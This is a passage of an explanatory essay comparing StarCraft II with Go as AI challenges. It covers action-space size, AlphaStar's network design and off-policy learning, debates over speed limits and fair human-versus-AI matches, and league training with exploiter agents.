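It would also allow a program to use tree search, but the search would be slow. At the speeds estimated above, running 1,600 simulations for each of the 1,600 decisions in a ten-minute game would take one core two and a half to five days. Many cores could shorten that for a single match, but AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games played with search, and playing that many at this rate would take an impractical amount of computing.

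AlphaStar would gain very little from a pause button. Its network does the same amount of computing for each decision however much time it has, so a pause would only remove its short delays. A human opponent could use the pause to check every base, plan an attack and give careful orders to each group of units. People would probably beat AlphaStar more often if both sides could pause, so playing in real time made it easier for AlphaStar to beat them.

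## The number of possible actions

A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, or passes. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that a StarCraft II player has about 10⁸ possible actions. Their 2019 paper on AlphaStar puts the number at about 10²⁶. The game was nearly the same in both years, but the researchers had changed the interface, which is the set of commands a program can use to play.

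### From mouse clicks to complete orders

The 2017 interface imitates a person using a mouse and keyboard. It has about 300 commands, and many of them need further details, such as a point on the screen, which is represented as a coarse grid.

The paper doesn't give the calculation behind its figure of 10⁸ possible actions, but a single command could account for almost all of them. Players select units by choosing two opposite corners of a rectangle around them. On a grid of 84 by 84 points, there are 7,056 choices for each corner. The program also chooses whether to add the new units to those already selected, so the total is 7,056 × 7,056 × 2, or about 10⁸. On a 64 by 64 grid, the total would be only about 34 million.

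Many of these commands do the same thing. A program can draw the same rectangle starting from any of its four corners, and on a nearly empty screen most rectangles contain no units.

With this interface, moving some soldiers takes at least two actions, selecting them and sending them somewhere. *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a later DeepMind study (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), explains that AlphaStar's interface merges such steps, so one action can select units, choose a command and choose a target. Merging a selection that has 10⁸ possibilities with a move order that has about 14,000 gives more than 10¹² possible actions, although the player can't do anything new.

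### Where 10²⁶ comes from

The 2019 paper doesn't show its calculation either, but multiplying the parts of an AlphaStar action gives a number of the right size.

| Part of the action | Possibilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which units act | 2⁵⁵, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | Assumes 55 units, each of which is either included or not |
| Which point they aim at | 256 × 256 = 65,536 | The paper's grid of target points |
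| What they do | About 500 | The paper gives "several hundred" types of action |
| How long to wait before looking again | About 45 | Assumes waits of up to two seconds, counted in game steps |
| Whether to act now or after earlier orders | 2 | The paper's list of the parts of an action |
| All together | About 10²⁶ | |

Vinyals and colleagues don't say how many units or possible waits they assumed. The figure of 55 units is a guess chosen to match their total, though it is a plausible number of workers and soldiers for the middle of a game.

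The number of units matters far more than anything else in the table, because each additional unit doubles the number of possible actions. At the start of a game in 2019, a player had 12 workers and one building, which gives about 2 × 10¹³ actions. With 100 units, there are about 4 × 10³⁹.

The product also includes many actions that don't exist. Training a worker doesn't need a target on the map, for example, and most buildings can't attack.

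*A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, estimates the number of possible actions in the older game, Brood War. It assumes that a program can give every unit a separate order at the same moment. With 50 to 200 units and about ten sensible orders for each, there are between 10⁵⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ possible actions, far more than 10²⁶, even though the survey counts only eight directions of movement.

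The gap between Go and StarCraft II looks less extreme if we count the yes-or-no questions needed to identify one action, with each answer halving the remaining possibilities. A Go move takes at most nine questions, and one of 10²⁶ StarCraft II actions takes 87. Over a whole game, this comes to about 900 questions for one Go player's 100 moves and about 140,000 for the 1,600 decisions AlphaStar makes in ten minutes.

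### Counting positions

Estimates of the number of possible positions have similar problems. Most of the 1.7 × 10¹⁷² ways to arrange stones on a Go board break the rules, because they contain stones that a player should already have captured. According to MathWorld, John Tromp determined the exact number of legal positions in January 2016. It is about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, so roughly one arrangement in 80 is legal.

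The figure of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible states for StarCraft comes from Ontañón and colleagues' survey of Brood War. They assumed 400 units on a map of 128 by 128 squares. Each unit can be in any of 16,384 places, and 16,384⁴⁰⁰ is about 10¹⁶⁸⁵. They point out that this leaves out the units' other properties, such as health, so the true number is larger.

The calculation also treats every unit as unique, so it counts a new position when two identical soldiers swap places. If all 400 units were identical, there would be fewer than 10⁸²⁰ positions. The count also depends heavily on the size of the map. On a map twice as long and twice as wide, the same 400 units have about 10¹⁹²⁶ positions, which is 10²⁴¹ times as many, but the game would presumably not be 10²⁴¹ times harder.

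Plaat writes that games with more positions are generally harder for both people and computers. This is a reasonable rough rule for board games, but the number of moves available in each position is a worse guide to difficulty. By Plaat's figures, a typical backgammon position has about 250 possible moves, as in Go. Yet TD-Gammon, a program with a small neural network, played backgammon at world-champion level in the 1990s, more than 20 years before AlphaGo.

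### Actions that make no difference

If Blizzard let players choose one of a million colors for their soldiers with every order, the number of possible actions would grow a millionfold, but the game would be no harder.

Many decisions in StarCraft II can be carried out in a large number of nearly equivalent ways. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun et al., 2018) gives the example of a Zerg player building a Roach Warren, which makes it possible to produce a stronger kind of soldier. The timing matters a great deal, but almost any worker can build it, and almost any spot near the base will do. With 40 workers and 2,000 spots, a program that treats every combination as a separate action has 80,000 ways to carry out this one decision. Sun's team instead had their program choose among 165 macro-actions and used hand-written rules to fill in the details.

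A program can also learn which commands are related. *The Natural Language of Actions* (2019) represents each of more than 500 StarCraft II commands as a list of numbers, learned from which commands players give around the same time. Commands for the same race end up with similar numbers, and so do some commands that belong to the same common strategy. Related commands aren't interchangeable, but a program could use what it learns about one to make better guesses about others.

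### How AlphaStar chooses an action

AlphaStar never compares 10²⁶ actions with each other. Its network makes a series of smaller choices, and each one takes the earlier ones into account. It picks the type of action (what), the wait before its next look at the game (when), whether to carry out the order now or later, the units (who), and finally the target (where). The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of the parts:

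P(action) = P(what) × P(when | what) × P(now or later | what, when) × P(who | all of these) × P(where | all of these and who)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, if the five probabilities are 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of this exact action is about 1 percent.

The network picks units one at a time, taking its earlier picks into account. In the version Mathieu and colleagues describe, it makes 64 picks. If each is from a list of at most 512 units, this requires calculating about 33,000 scores. The scores for target points and the other parts bring the total to about 100,000, which is easy for a computer.

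The choices of command and units have to depend on each other, or the network would give nonsensical orders. Suppose a good player in some situation sends the army to attack half the time and the workers to mine the other half. A network that chose the command and the units independently would send the workers to attack a quarter of the time and the army to mine another quarter. A network that picks the units after it has picked "attack" can avoid this.

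Language models write in the same way, choosing each word given the words before it, a comparison that Vinyals and colleagues also make. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ sequences of six words, which is more than the number of actions in StarCraft II, but language models write long texts without trouble. So 10²⁶ actions shouldn't be especially difficult for a network that learns by imitation, as long as it chooses each action in parts and has enough examples.

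### What each part of the network added

DeepMind tested how much the network's design mattered by starting with a basic version and adding one component at a time. Each version learned only by imitating human games, then played Protoss against one of the game's strong built-in opponents.

| Version of the network | Games won |
|---|---|
| Basic network | 0% |
| With a choice of how long to wait | 7% |
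| With a pointer network as well | 36% |
| With a transformer as well | 71% |
| With scatter connections as well | 87% |

The pointer network picks units. It scores each unit on the current list, so it works with any number of units and can select any group of them. The transformer lets the network's description of each unit take all the other units into account, so a soldier can be represented differently when ten enemies are nearby. Scatter connections place these descriptions at the units' positions on the network's internal map, so that the network can relate the units to the terrain when it chooses a target.

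The pointer network added about 350 Elo points, the transformer 255 and the scatter connections 175. These gains might have been different if DeepMind had added the components in another order. Only the pointer network deals mainly with choosing actions, while the transformer helps the program process its observations. The experiment suggests that AlphaStar needed a suitable way to choose units, but also that much of the difficulty was in interpreting the state of the game.

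### Learning from recorded games

Mathieu and colleagues trained programs entirely on recorded human games, which contained about 3.5 billion decisions. Even if all these decisions were different, they would cover only one in every 3 × 10¹⁶ possible actions. Yet a program that imitated them won 88 percent of its games against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. The program didn't need to see every action, because it could learn about the parts of an action separately and apply what it learned to new combinations.

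The team then improved on imitation by learning from who won the recorded games. To keep things simple, they improved only the choice of action type and the length of the wait, and copied people for everything else, including the units and the target. The new program won 98 percent of its games against the same opponent. According to the team's ratings, it would beat the imitating program about 72 percent of the time. A program can therefore improve a lot without learning anything new about the choices that make up most of the 10²⁶. The new program was still much weaker than AlphaStar, which was rated about 1,400 points higher and trained with vastly more computing power.

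To test whether tree search can work with StarCraft II's many possible actions, researchers adapted MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game. Before each decision, the adapted program sampled several actions from its policy and searched only among those. Searching while playing raised its rating from 1,425 to 1,578, which means it would win about 70 percent of games against the version that didn't search.

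But the program got worse when it also used search during training, as AlphaGo Zero does. It soon chose only a few actions and greatly overestimated their value. The team thinks the search picked actions that were rare or missing in the human games, so the network had no good basis for judging them. A program that could try these actions in real games might have corrected its mistakes, so this kind of training may still work in StarCraft II.

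### Learning from old games

AlphaStar continued to learn by playing, and the number of actions caused a different problem at this stage. The machines that played the games received an updated copy of the network every ten seconds, and training used each piece of a game twice, so the program was always learning from games that a slightly older version of itself had played.

When a program learns from games played by an older version of itself, it usually corrects for the difference by dividing the new version's probability of taking each action by the old version's. If the new probability is 0.1 and the old one was 0.2, the ratio is 0.5. When the program judges an action by what happened several decisions later, it multiplies the ratios of the decisions in between. A method called V-trace, which AlphaStar used, counts ratios above 1 as 1, so each added decision either shrinks the product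 or leaves it unchanged.

When a program learns from games played by an older version of its policy, it weights what happened by the ratio between the new policy's probability of taking the same actions and the old policy's. This ratio shrinks quickly when each action combines many choices. Suppose an order involves picking 20 units, and the new policy is 5 percent less likely to make each pick. The ratio for the order is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. After five such orders, it has fallen to 0.006, so the program learns almost nothing from what happened after that. If each order were a single choice with a ratio of 0.95, the product after five orders would still be 0.77. AlphaStar makes five decisions in about two seconds, while the consequences of a decision can take minutes to appear.

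Much of this lost experience would have been useful. If ten identical soldiers are standing together, it doesn't matter which five attack, but the correction treats each group of five as a different action.

Vinyals and colleagues dealt with the problem in three ways:

- **Separate corrections:** They corrected the type of action, the wait and the remaining choices separately. If the new policy prefers different soldiers, the program can still learn that it was a good idea to attack.
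- **No correction for the value function:** The value function learned from a mix of its own later estimates and the final result, using a method called TD(λ). This introduces some error, because an older version played the games, but it makes the estimates steadier.
- **An "upgoing" update:** This gives an action credit for what follows as long as the program keeps making decisions that are at least as good as expected. When it makes a bad decision, the credit stops there.

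As an example of the upgoing update, suppose the value function rates a position at 0, and two good decisions raise the value to 0.2 and then 0.4. The program then makes a blunder and loses the game. If it learned only from the final result of −1, it would become less likely to repeat the two good decisions. The upgoing update instead gives both credit for reaching 0.4.

DeepMind measured the effect of some of these remedies by training Protoss programs on one map against ten fixed opponents. With V-trace alone, the program won 49 percent of its games on average. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73 percent, and also adding the upgoing update raised it to 82 percent. Together, the two additions raised the win rate by 33 points, while letting the value function see the opponent's side during training raised it by 60 in a similar test. The experiment doesn't show how much the separate corrections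 helped.

AlphaGo Zero also learned from older games but needed no such correction. Its search had already compared the moves in each stored position, so the network could learn which were better even if a newer version would have played differently. AlphaStar had no search, so it could only learn from how its chosen actions turned out.

### Arimaa

Omar Syed invented the board game Arimaa in 2002 to be hard for computers and easy for people to learn. Two players use a chess set, and each tries to get one of their weakest pieces to the other side of the board. According to Zhong's thesis on an early Arimaa program, the game has so many possible moves because a player can take up to four steps in a turn. The Chessprogramming wiki gives an average of about 17,281 possible moves per turn, roughly 70 times as many as in Go. In Brian Haskin's analysis of recorded games, *A Look at the Arimaa Branching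 Factor*, the median peaked at 21,435 moves on the sixth turn for the losing side.

In 2003 Syed offered $10,000 for a program that could beat the best human Arimaa players before 2020 (Syed, 2015). David Wu, who later created KataGo, won the prize in 2015 with a program called Sharp, which beat three strong players with seven wins and two losses. In *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, Wu credits a more selective search and a better way of evaluating positions. According to a profile by Harvard's engineering school, the program focused on promising moves and mostly ignored the rest, much as people do.

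Sharp won a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so programs overtook the best Arimaa players before the best Go players, even though Arimaa has many more possible moves. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because far fewer people play Arimaa and nobody had more than 13 years' experience of it. The best Go players were probably much closer to perfect play.

In Arimaa, too, the count depends heavily on what we call one action. If each of the four steps in a turn counted as a separate choice, a player would have only about 11 or 12 options at a time. A program that sees the whole board and knows the exact rules can search through these steps, but AlphaStar could not search this way in StarCraft II.

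### Robot control

Some robots have nearly as many possible actions as a StarCraft II player. A robot hand with 20 joints, each of which can move to one of 11 positions, has 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, possible commands at every moment, and more if the joints are controlled more finely. Mathieu and colleagues nevertheless list robotics, along with Go and StarCraft II, as an area where reinforcement learning has had considerable success.

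A large number of possible actions is less of a problem for robots, because similar commands usually have similar effects. If a network bends a finger slightly too far, the result is usually only slightly wrong, so the network can learn from commands that are close to the right one. In StarCraft II, nearby target points also usually have similar effects, but different buildings do not. Robots can also often get frequent rewards, for instance each time a hand moves closer to an object, whereas AlphaStar's reward for winning came only at the end of the game, after thousands of actions.

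The successes in Arimaa and robotics suggest that a large number of actions isn't a serious obstacle by itself. It made StarCraft II harder mainly because AlphaStar didn't use search to compare actions and got feedback on whether they had worked only much later.

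## Speed and precision of control

Unlike a Go player, a StarCraft II player who knows what 50 units should do still has to give the orders with a mouse and keyboard while the game keeps running. People practice this for years, but a program can send its orders directly to the game.

Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), which counts every command, including selecting units, whether or not it has any effect. Effective actions per minute (EPM) leaves out repeated and empty commands, and can be much lower. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, which studies progress in AI, played one match at 50 APM and another at 130 for *The Unexpected Difficulty of Comparing AlphaStar to Humans*. He reached 130 by adding pointless commands, and did about equally well in both matches.

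EPM is also an imperfect measure of skill. Zerg players produce units by transforming larvae, and holding down one key repeats that order many times a second. Korzekwa found that Serral, the 2018 world champion, once reached 600 APM for ten seconds partly by doing this. Each repeated order produced a unit, but these orders were much easier to give than the same number of precise clicks in a battle.

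Players' attention is limited too. The camera shows one part of the map in detail, and players have to move it to look elsewhere. To save time, they assign units and buildings to control groups, which they can select with number keys without moving the camera.

### How a smaller army can win

Suppose six soldiers fight seven identical ones. Each soldier fires once per round and dies after six hits. The six all shoot at the same enemy, while the seven spread their fire evenly. The six kill one enemy per round, so over the battle their opponents fire 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 shots. Each of the six takes at most five hits, so the smaller army wins without losing anyone. If both sides concentrate their fire, the seven win with four soldiers left.

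Concentrating fire takes only about one order per round, but other techniques take many more. Protoss soldiers called Stalkers can teleport a short distance, so a player can pull a wounded one out of range while the others keep shooting. Doing this for every wounded Stalker in a big battle takes many fast, precise orders, and a person soon falls behind.

Blizzard designed the units' strengths and costs for players with human limits on speed and precision. Immortals, a heavier kind of Protoss soldier, are supposed to beat Stalkers, but a large group of Stalkers can win if someone controls each one perfectly. As Vinyals and colleagues put it, removing the limits changes the nature of the game. It also simplifies the strategy, because a player who can win with the same army against almost anything has little reason to scout or change plans.

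### Hard for people, easy for programs

Speed and precision should make StarCraft II easier for programs than for people. Older programs used this advantage but still lost to strong casual players, because fast control could not make up for poor decisions about everything else.

Fast, precise control can give a program an unfair advantage, which makes it hard to tell whether a win came from good decisions. Control makes the game harder for the program when researchers impose human limits or a human-like interface. During training, a program may also improve its control instead of learning new plans, if better control improves its results more quickly.

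### The matches against TLO and MaNa

AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018, beating Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on December 12. TLO specializes in Zerg but played Protoss, the only race this version could play or had trained against. On December 19, after another week of training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. This was more impressive because MaNa specializes in Protoss and DeepMind ranked him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

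All ten games took place on one map. AlphaStar did not have to move a camera to see everything its units could see. Each opponent faced a different agent from the league in every game, so a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might not have been there in the next.

DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on January 24, 2019, when MaNa played a new version that had to move a camera, and this time he won. He repeatedly threatened AlphaStar's base with soldiers in a flying transport. AlphaStar could have built a single Phoenix, a fighter aircraft, to shoot the transport down, but it sent Oracles, which cannot hit flying units, to chase it.

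Korzekwa gives three possible reasons for the loss: the agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have trained too little, or it may always have had weaknesses that MaNa had now learned to exploit. He thinks the first two are the most likely. The new agent seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for only seven days, the same as the agents that beat TLO, which had lost 94 percent of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa.

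The camera seems to have made little difference in games against other programs. The version that used one became almost as strong as the version without, and both passed 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal scale. But that scale was a poor predictor of strength against people. In late 2019, a Protoss version that had trained for 44 days, with a camera and a stricter speed limit, was rated only 6,275 online.

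MaNa's win shows that the agent could make a mistake that a professional would quickly have corrected and that faster control would not have fixed, but one game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How fast AlphaStar was in battle

In announcing the results, DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, though keys that rapidly repeat a command inflated TLO's figure. Five days later, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

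The averages are misleading because the players were fast at different times. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's highest APM over five seconds was 495 and MaNa's was 615. But Korzekwa found that MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle, when nearly every action moved a unit, picked a target or used a special ability.

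To find out how fast people act in battle, Korzekwa examined 15 tournament games involving players known for their speed. Their five-second peaks outside battle were often 550 to 600 APM. In battle the peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, and he found no clear case above about 450 once he set aside repeated clicks and orders to factories. One player won a game with a battle peak of only 215.

In the five games against MaNa, AlphaStar's lowest battle peak in a win was just under 500 APM. On 14 occasions, it averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of battle, with no wasted actions or misplaced clicks. At 500 APM, a player makes about 42 actions in five seconds, compared with 17 to 29 at the usual professional peaks.

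Korzekwa concludes that this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. He acknowledges that he chose which moments counted as battles without being an expert player, and that his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. But these errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The matches therefore showed that AlphaStar could beat professionals, but not that it made better decisions.

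### The limits for the online games

For the online games in 2019, DeepMind set new limits after consulting professional players and Blizzard employees. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute.

The game's own counter gives higher numbers, probably because one AlphaStar action can both select units and give them an order. Vinyals and colleagues report these EPM figures for AlphaStar and for human players online:

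| Race | Player | Average EPM | Level exceeded 0.1% of the time | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| | People | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| | People | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| | People | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar was slightly faster than people on average and had much lower peaks. The human Zerg player who reached 4,166 actions per minute (APM) was almost certainly holding down a key. The table doesn't separate battles from the rest of the game, so it can't show whether AlphaStar was faster in battle. Korzekwa watched replays that players had posted of suspected AlphaStar games and saw peaks of at most 380 APM, none of them in battle.

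AlphaStar's interface still differed from a person's. The program received a list of units instead of a picture, and the list included details that people have to remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy unit can fire again. It could select any group of its units anywhere on the map without control groups. But it chose target points from a grid, which made it less precise than a person when aiming at something on the screen.

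TLO, also an author of the paper, wrote of the new version, "While AlphaStar has excellent and precise control it doesn't feel superhuman." He found it better than people in some respects and worse in others.

### Changing the speed limit

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different speed limits and rated them against the same set of opponents. On their scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and one of the game's strong built-in opponents is rated 603.

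| Speed limit | Actions allowed in five seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the normal limit | About 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | Any number | 1,392 |

Halving the normal limit on actions made almost no difference, but cutting it to a tenth weakened the agent a lot. By the paper's formula for converting ratings into results, the agent with the normal limit would win about 73 percent of its games against the agent with a tenth of that limit. The slowest agent, with about 26 actions a minute, was still rated more than 500 points above the built-in opponent.

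Agents allowed to act faster did worse. The agent with the normal speed limit would win about 59 percent of its games against the one with no limit, even though removing the limit only added to what an agent could do. DeepMind suggests that the faster agents may have spent their training refining their control in battle instead of learning varied strategies.

Suppose two equally skilled agents play at human speed, and the one with the better plan wins 60 percent of games. Without a speed limit, battles might depend so much on control that the better plan would win only 51 percent. An agent would then need about 100 times as many games to learn which plan was better. It would need far fewer to detect small improvements in control, so training would mostly reward those.

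DeepMind didn't test this explanation directly, and others are possible. AlphaStar's training penalized it for straying too far from human play, and an agent giving orders at several times human speed would probably stray further. The experiment was also short. Each agent trained for 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the number implied by the full system's processing speed over its 44 days. With more time, an agent without a limit might perfect its control first and then learn better plans.

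The experiment used one map, with Protoss on both sides. DeepMind played thousands of games to rate each agent, so the ratings are precise, but two training runs with identical settings can still produce agents of different strength. The drop of almost 400 points at the lowest limit is too large to dismiss, while the drop of 148 points without a limit is weaker evidence.

If the result holds, the limits on AlphaStar's control don't explain why it was weaker than the champions. Relaxing them would have made its wins less convincing without making it stronger, at least in a training run of that length.

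### The cost of the camera

DeepMind tested how the camera affected agents that had only imitated human games. Against a strong built-in opponent, these agents won 96 percent of games without the camera and 87 percent with it.

A camera makes the game harder because the agent has to decide where to look, use actions to move the camera, and remember what is happening elsewhere. Go programs always see the whole board. Even so, in the January 2019 tests, the camera agent became almost as strong as the agent without a camera after a week of reinforcement learning, so training can probably overcome most of this disadvantage.

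Playing from the screen image with a simulated mouse would be harder. In early 2019 Korzekwa asked 20 friends and colleagues when a program would clearly beat the best players that way, at human speed. The median answer was two years, but no program had done it by then. This may be only weak evidence of the difficulty, because DeepMind had already stopped publishing stronger StarCraft II programs.

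### Whether fast control is a form of thinking

Some strong StarCraft players think APM in battle is limited mainly by how quickly people can work out which unit to move and where. In their view, people's hands could move much faster than they do in battle, and MaNa's burst of 615 APM is an example. Beginners take seconds to see what professionals see almost instantly, because professionals have spent years learning to recognize situations. On this view, AlphaStar's 500 APM in battle meant it was making 500 good decisions a minute.

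This argument is partly right. AlphaStar had to learn which orders were good, since sending random orders quickly would not win a battle. But MaNa's burst of actions came from pressing a few keys over and over. Clicking on one wounded soldier in a moving crowd is physically much harder, and a program that specifies the unit directly can't miss, so part of AlphaStar's advantage was physical.

The argument also weakens the claim that the game is deep. If professionals win mainly by making small decisions quickly, a program can beat them by making the same decisions faster, without understanding the game better. Korzekwa interprets AlphaStar's success as showing either that AI can plan far ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or that tasks that seem to require these abilities don't require them at a high level.

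DeepMind's experiment with speed limits gives some support to the first reading. An agent limited to 11 actions every five seconds was as strong as one allowed 22, so it must have been making good decisions at a modest speed. However, Vinyals and colleagues tested the slower agents only against other programs, not against people.

### What would count as a fair match

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) go further, arguing that a completely fair comparison is impossible because a program would have to be human, or very close to it, in body, mind and social life before a game could show that it had human-level intelligence.

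Players made similar complaints about earlier matches. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov pointed out that computers don't need rest and that he had not been able to study the program's earlier games. Dota 2 players objected that OpenAI's program could read the health and attack strength of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on each one. The program took about 200 milliseconds to react, roughly as long as a person, but it still interrupted enemy spells in ways that seemed impossible for people. When OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, it won 99.4 percent of its competitive games, although one team beat it ten times in a row.

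Not everyone thinks researchers should remove such advantages. Canaan and colleagues cite a defense of AlphaStar's unit control on the grounds that DeepMind wants methods for solving real problems, so a program should make the most of its strengths. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) suggests common standards for reporting results as a practical way forward.

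A program's speed has to be limited to test whether it plans as well as a person, though there is no reason to slow it down if the goal is only to win battles. If the limit is too loose, the test will overestimate the program's planning.

Observers have also held StarCraft II programs to a stricter standard than Go programs. AlphaGo examined far more positions than Lee Sedol could, and few people called this unfair, because calculating ahead is part of what Go tests. The stricter standard explains some of the apparent difference in difficulty.

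### A League of Legends match under human limits

On November 25, 2025, Elon Musk proposed an unusually strict test when he challenged the best human League of Legends team to a 2026 match against Grok 5, a language model that his company xAI was developing. Under the conditions quoted in *TLoL* (2025), Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with no better than normal human eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a person. It was supposed to learn games by reading the instructions and experimenting, according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*.

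According to Sheep Esports, T1, the South Korean team that had just won the 2025 world championship, accepted the match, and a co-founder of the game's publisher offered to discuss it. No date was announced at the time, and by early December 2026 there were no reports that the match had taken place. Grok 5 was also delayed, though in August 2026 Musk still planned to release it before the end of the year, according to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models.

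The limits on reactions and clicks would probably not have mattered much for language models, because they respond slowly. Grok 4.7, the slowest of nine models in D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters*, took a median of 26.1 seconds per answer. D20 Bench is a hobby project that has language models run fantasy role-playing games.

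## Strategies that beat each other in a circle

In a non-transitive game, it can happen that player A usually beats player B, B usually beats player C, and C usually beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example, and the rush, greedy and safe openings in the three-opening game form the same kind of circle.

StarCraft II's units beat each other in a similar way. DeepMind illustrates this with three Protoss units. Immortals beat Stalkers but can't shoot at aircraft such as Void Rays, while Stalkers can.

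A rating can't represent players who beat each other in a circle. If three players each win 80 percent of games against one of the others and 20 percent against the third, they all win half their games overall and get the same rating. Equal ratings wrongly predict that every match between them will be even.

### How self-play can go in circles

In plain self-play, a program trains only against its latest version. Suppose a program can build just one of the three armies at a time. Each army wins 80 percent of its games against the army it beats, and half against the same army. Version 1 builds Immortals, and every later version learns the army that does best against the version before it.

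| Version | Army | Wins against the previous version | Wins against version 1 | Apparent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immortals | | | 0 |
| 2 | Void Rays | 80% | 80% | 241 |
| 3 | Stalkers | 80% | 20% | 482 |
| 4 | Immortals | 80% | 50% | 722 |

Winning 80 percent of games corresponds to a lead of 241 points on the Elo scale. Comparing each version only with the one before it would suggest that the program had gained 722 points by version 4, although version 4 plays exactly like version 1. The program can also lose skills between versions. Version 2 could beat Immortals, but version 3 usually loses to them because its training never required that skill.

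A real program changes more gradually while improving in other ways, which makes a circle harder to notice. It also gets worse at strategies it no longer practices. If it tries Void Rays again after a long break, it plays them badly and loses, so training makes it even less likely to use them.

### Training against past versions

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which each new version trains against all earlier versions equally. In the example, version 3 would face Immortals in half its games and Void Rays in the other half. Void Rays would win 80 percent of games against Immortals and 50 percent against other Void Rays, for an average of 65 percent, while Stalkers would average 50 percent. Version 3 would therefore keep building Void Rays and still be able to beat Immortals. Over many rounds, the mixture of all versions approaches the Nash equilibrium, in which each army appears a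 third of the time.

This method wastes a lot of practice. After 100 versions, the program plays most of its games against opponents it almost always beats and learns little from them. If one old version has found a weakness, the program faces that version in only 1 percent of its games, so it can lose all of them and still have a high average win rate.

Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose opponents according to how hard they were to beat. If w is the program's current chance of beating an opponent, then

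share of games against an opponent = f(w) / (sum of f(w) over all past opponents)

The usual weighting is f(w) = (1 − w)ᵏ, where k is positive and a higher k concentrates training more on the hardest opponents. An opponent the program always beats (w = 1) gets a weight of zero. But a program that loses nearly every game also learns little, so struggling agents used f(w) = w(1 − w) instead, which favors opponents of about their own strength.

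Here are the shares for three past versions, with k set to 2 as an example:

| Past version | Chance of beating it | Equal shares | Hardest opponents: (1 − w)² | Closest opponents: w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 33% | 0.3% | 11% |
| B | 70% | 33% | 12% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 33% | 87% | 38% |

AlphaStar's main agents, the ones that later played people online, faced the latest main agents in 35 percent of their practice games and past players chosen by difficulty in 50 percent. In the other 15 percent, they faced older main agents they could no longer beat and specialists that had beaten them before.

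### Exploiters

These methods can only prepare a program for attacks that an earlier version has already discovered. DeepMind's league also included exploiters, agents whose only task was to find weaknesses. DeepMind compares them to friends who help a player practice by using one strategy and exposing the player's flaws.

There were two kinds:

- **Main exploiters** played against the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or after four billion steps of training, a frozen copy joined the league. The exploiter then started again from the network that imitated people, which already knew a variety of strategies.
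- **League exploiters** trained against every frozen player in the league, looking for strategies that none of them could beat. They joined the league under similar conditions, but started again only a quarter of the time.

An exploiter needed only one trick, even one that any prepared opponent would stop, because the main agents would learn to stop it by playing against the exploiter's frozen copy. At first, an exploiter often had no chance against the current main agents, so it played some of its games against their older copies.

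For each race, DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, so three-quarters of the computing went to agents that existed only to improve the main ones. The main agents never restarted, and a copy of each joined the league about every half day.

### What DeepMind's experiments found

DeepMind compared these methods in its usual small test, with one map, Protoss on both sides and ten billion steps of training. To measure forgetting, it repeatedly recorded each agent's win rate against whichever past version did best against that agent, then averaged these win rates over the training run.

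| Training opponents | Rating | Win rate against the most difficult past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, chosen by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half chosen by difficulty | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a much stronger agent than training only against past versions, but on average some earlier version beat it more than half the time. Combining the two methods solved this problem without weakening the agent. The 21-point rating difference between plain self-play and the combination is too small to matter, since it means the higher-rated agent would win about 51 percent of games between them.

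The forgetting was also mild. In the invented circle, the program won only 20 percent of games against the version two steps back. Plain self-play still won 46 percent against the past opponent it did worst against, so most of its improvement was real.

Exploiters made a bigger difference to strength. Adding main exploiters to the combined method raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the paper's formula, the final agent would win about 67 percent of games against the one trained without exploiters.

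This may overstate the benefit. The opponents used for rating included 20 league exploiters from DeepMind's full training run, so agents that had practiced against exploiters had already met similar opponents. The leagues with exploiters probably also used more computing power, since the extra agents had to train too.

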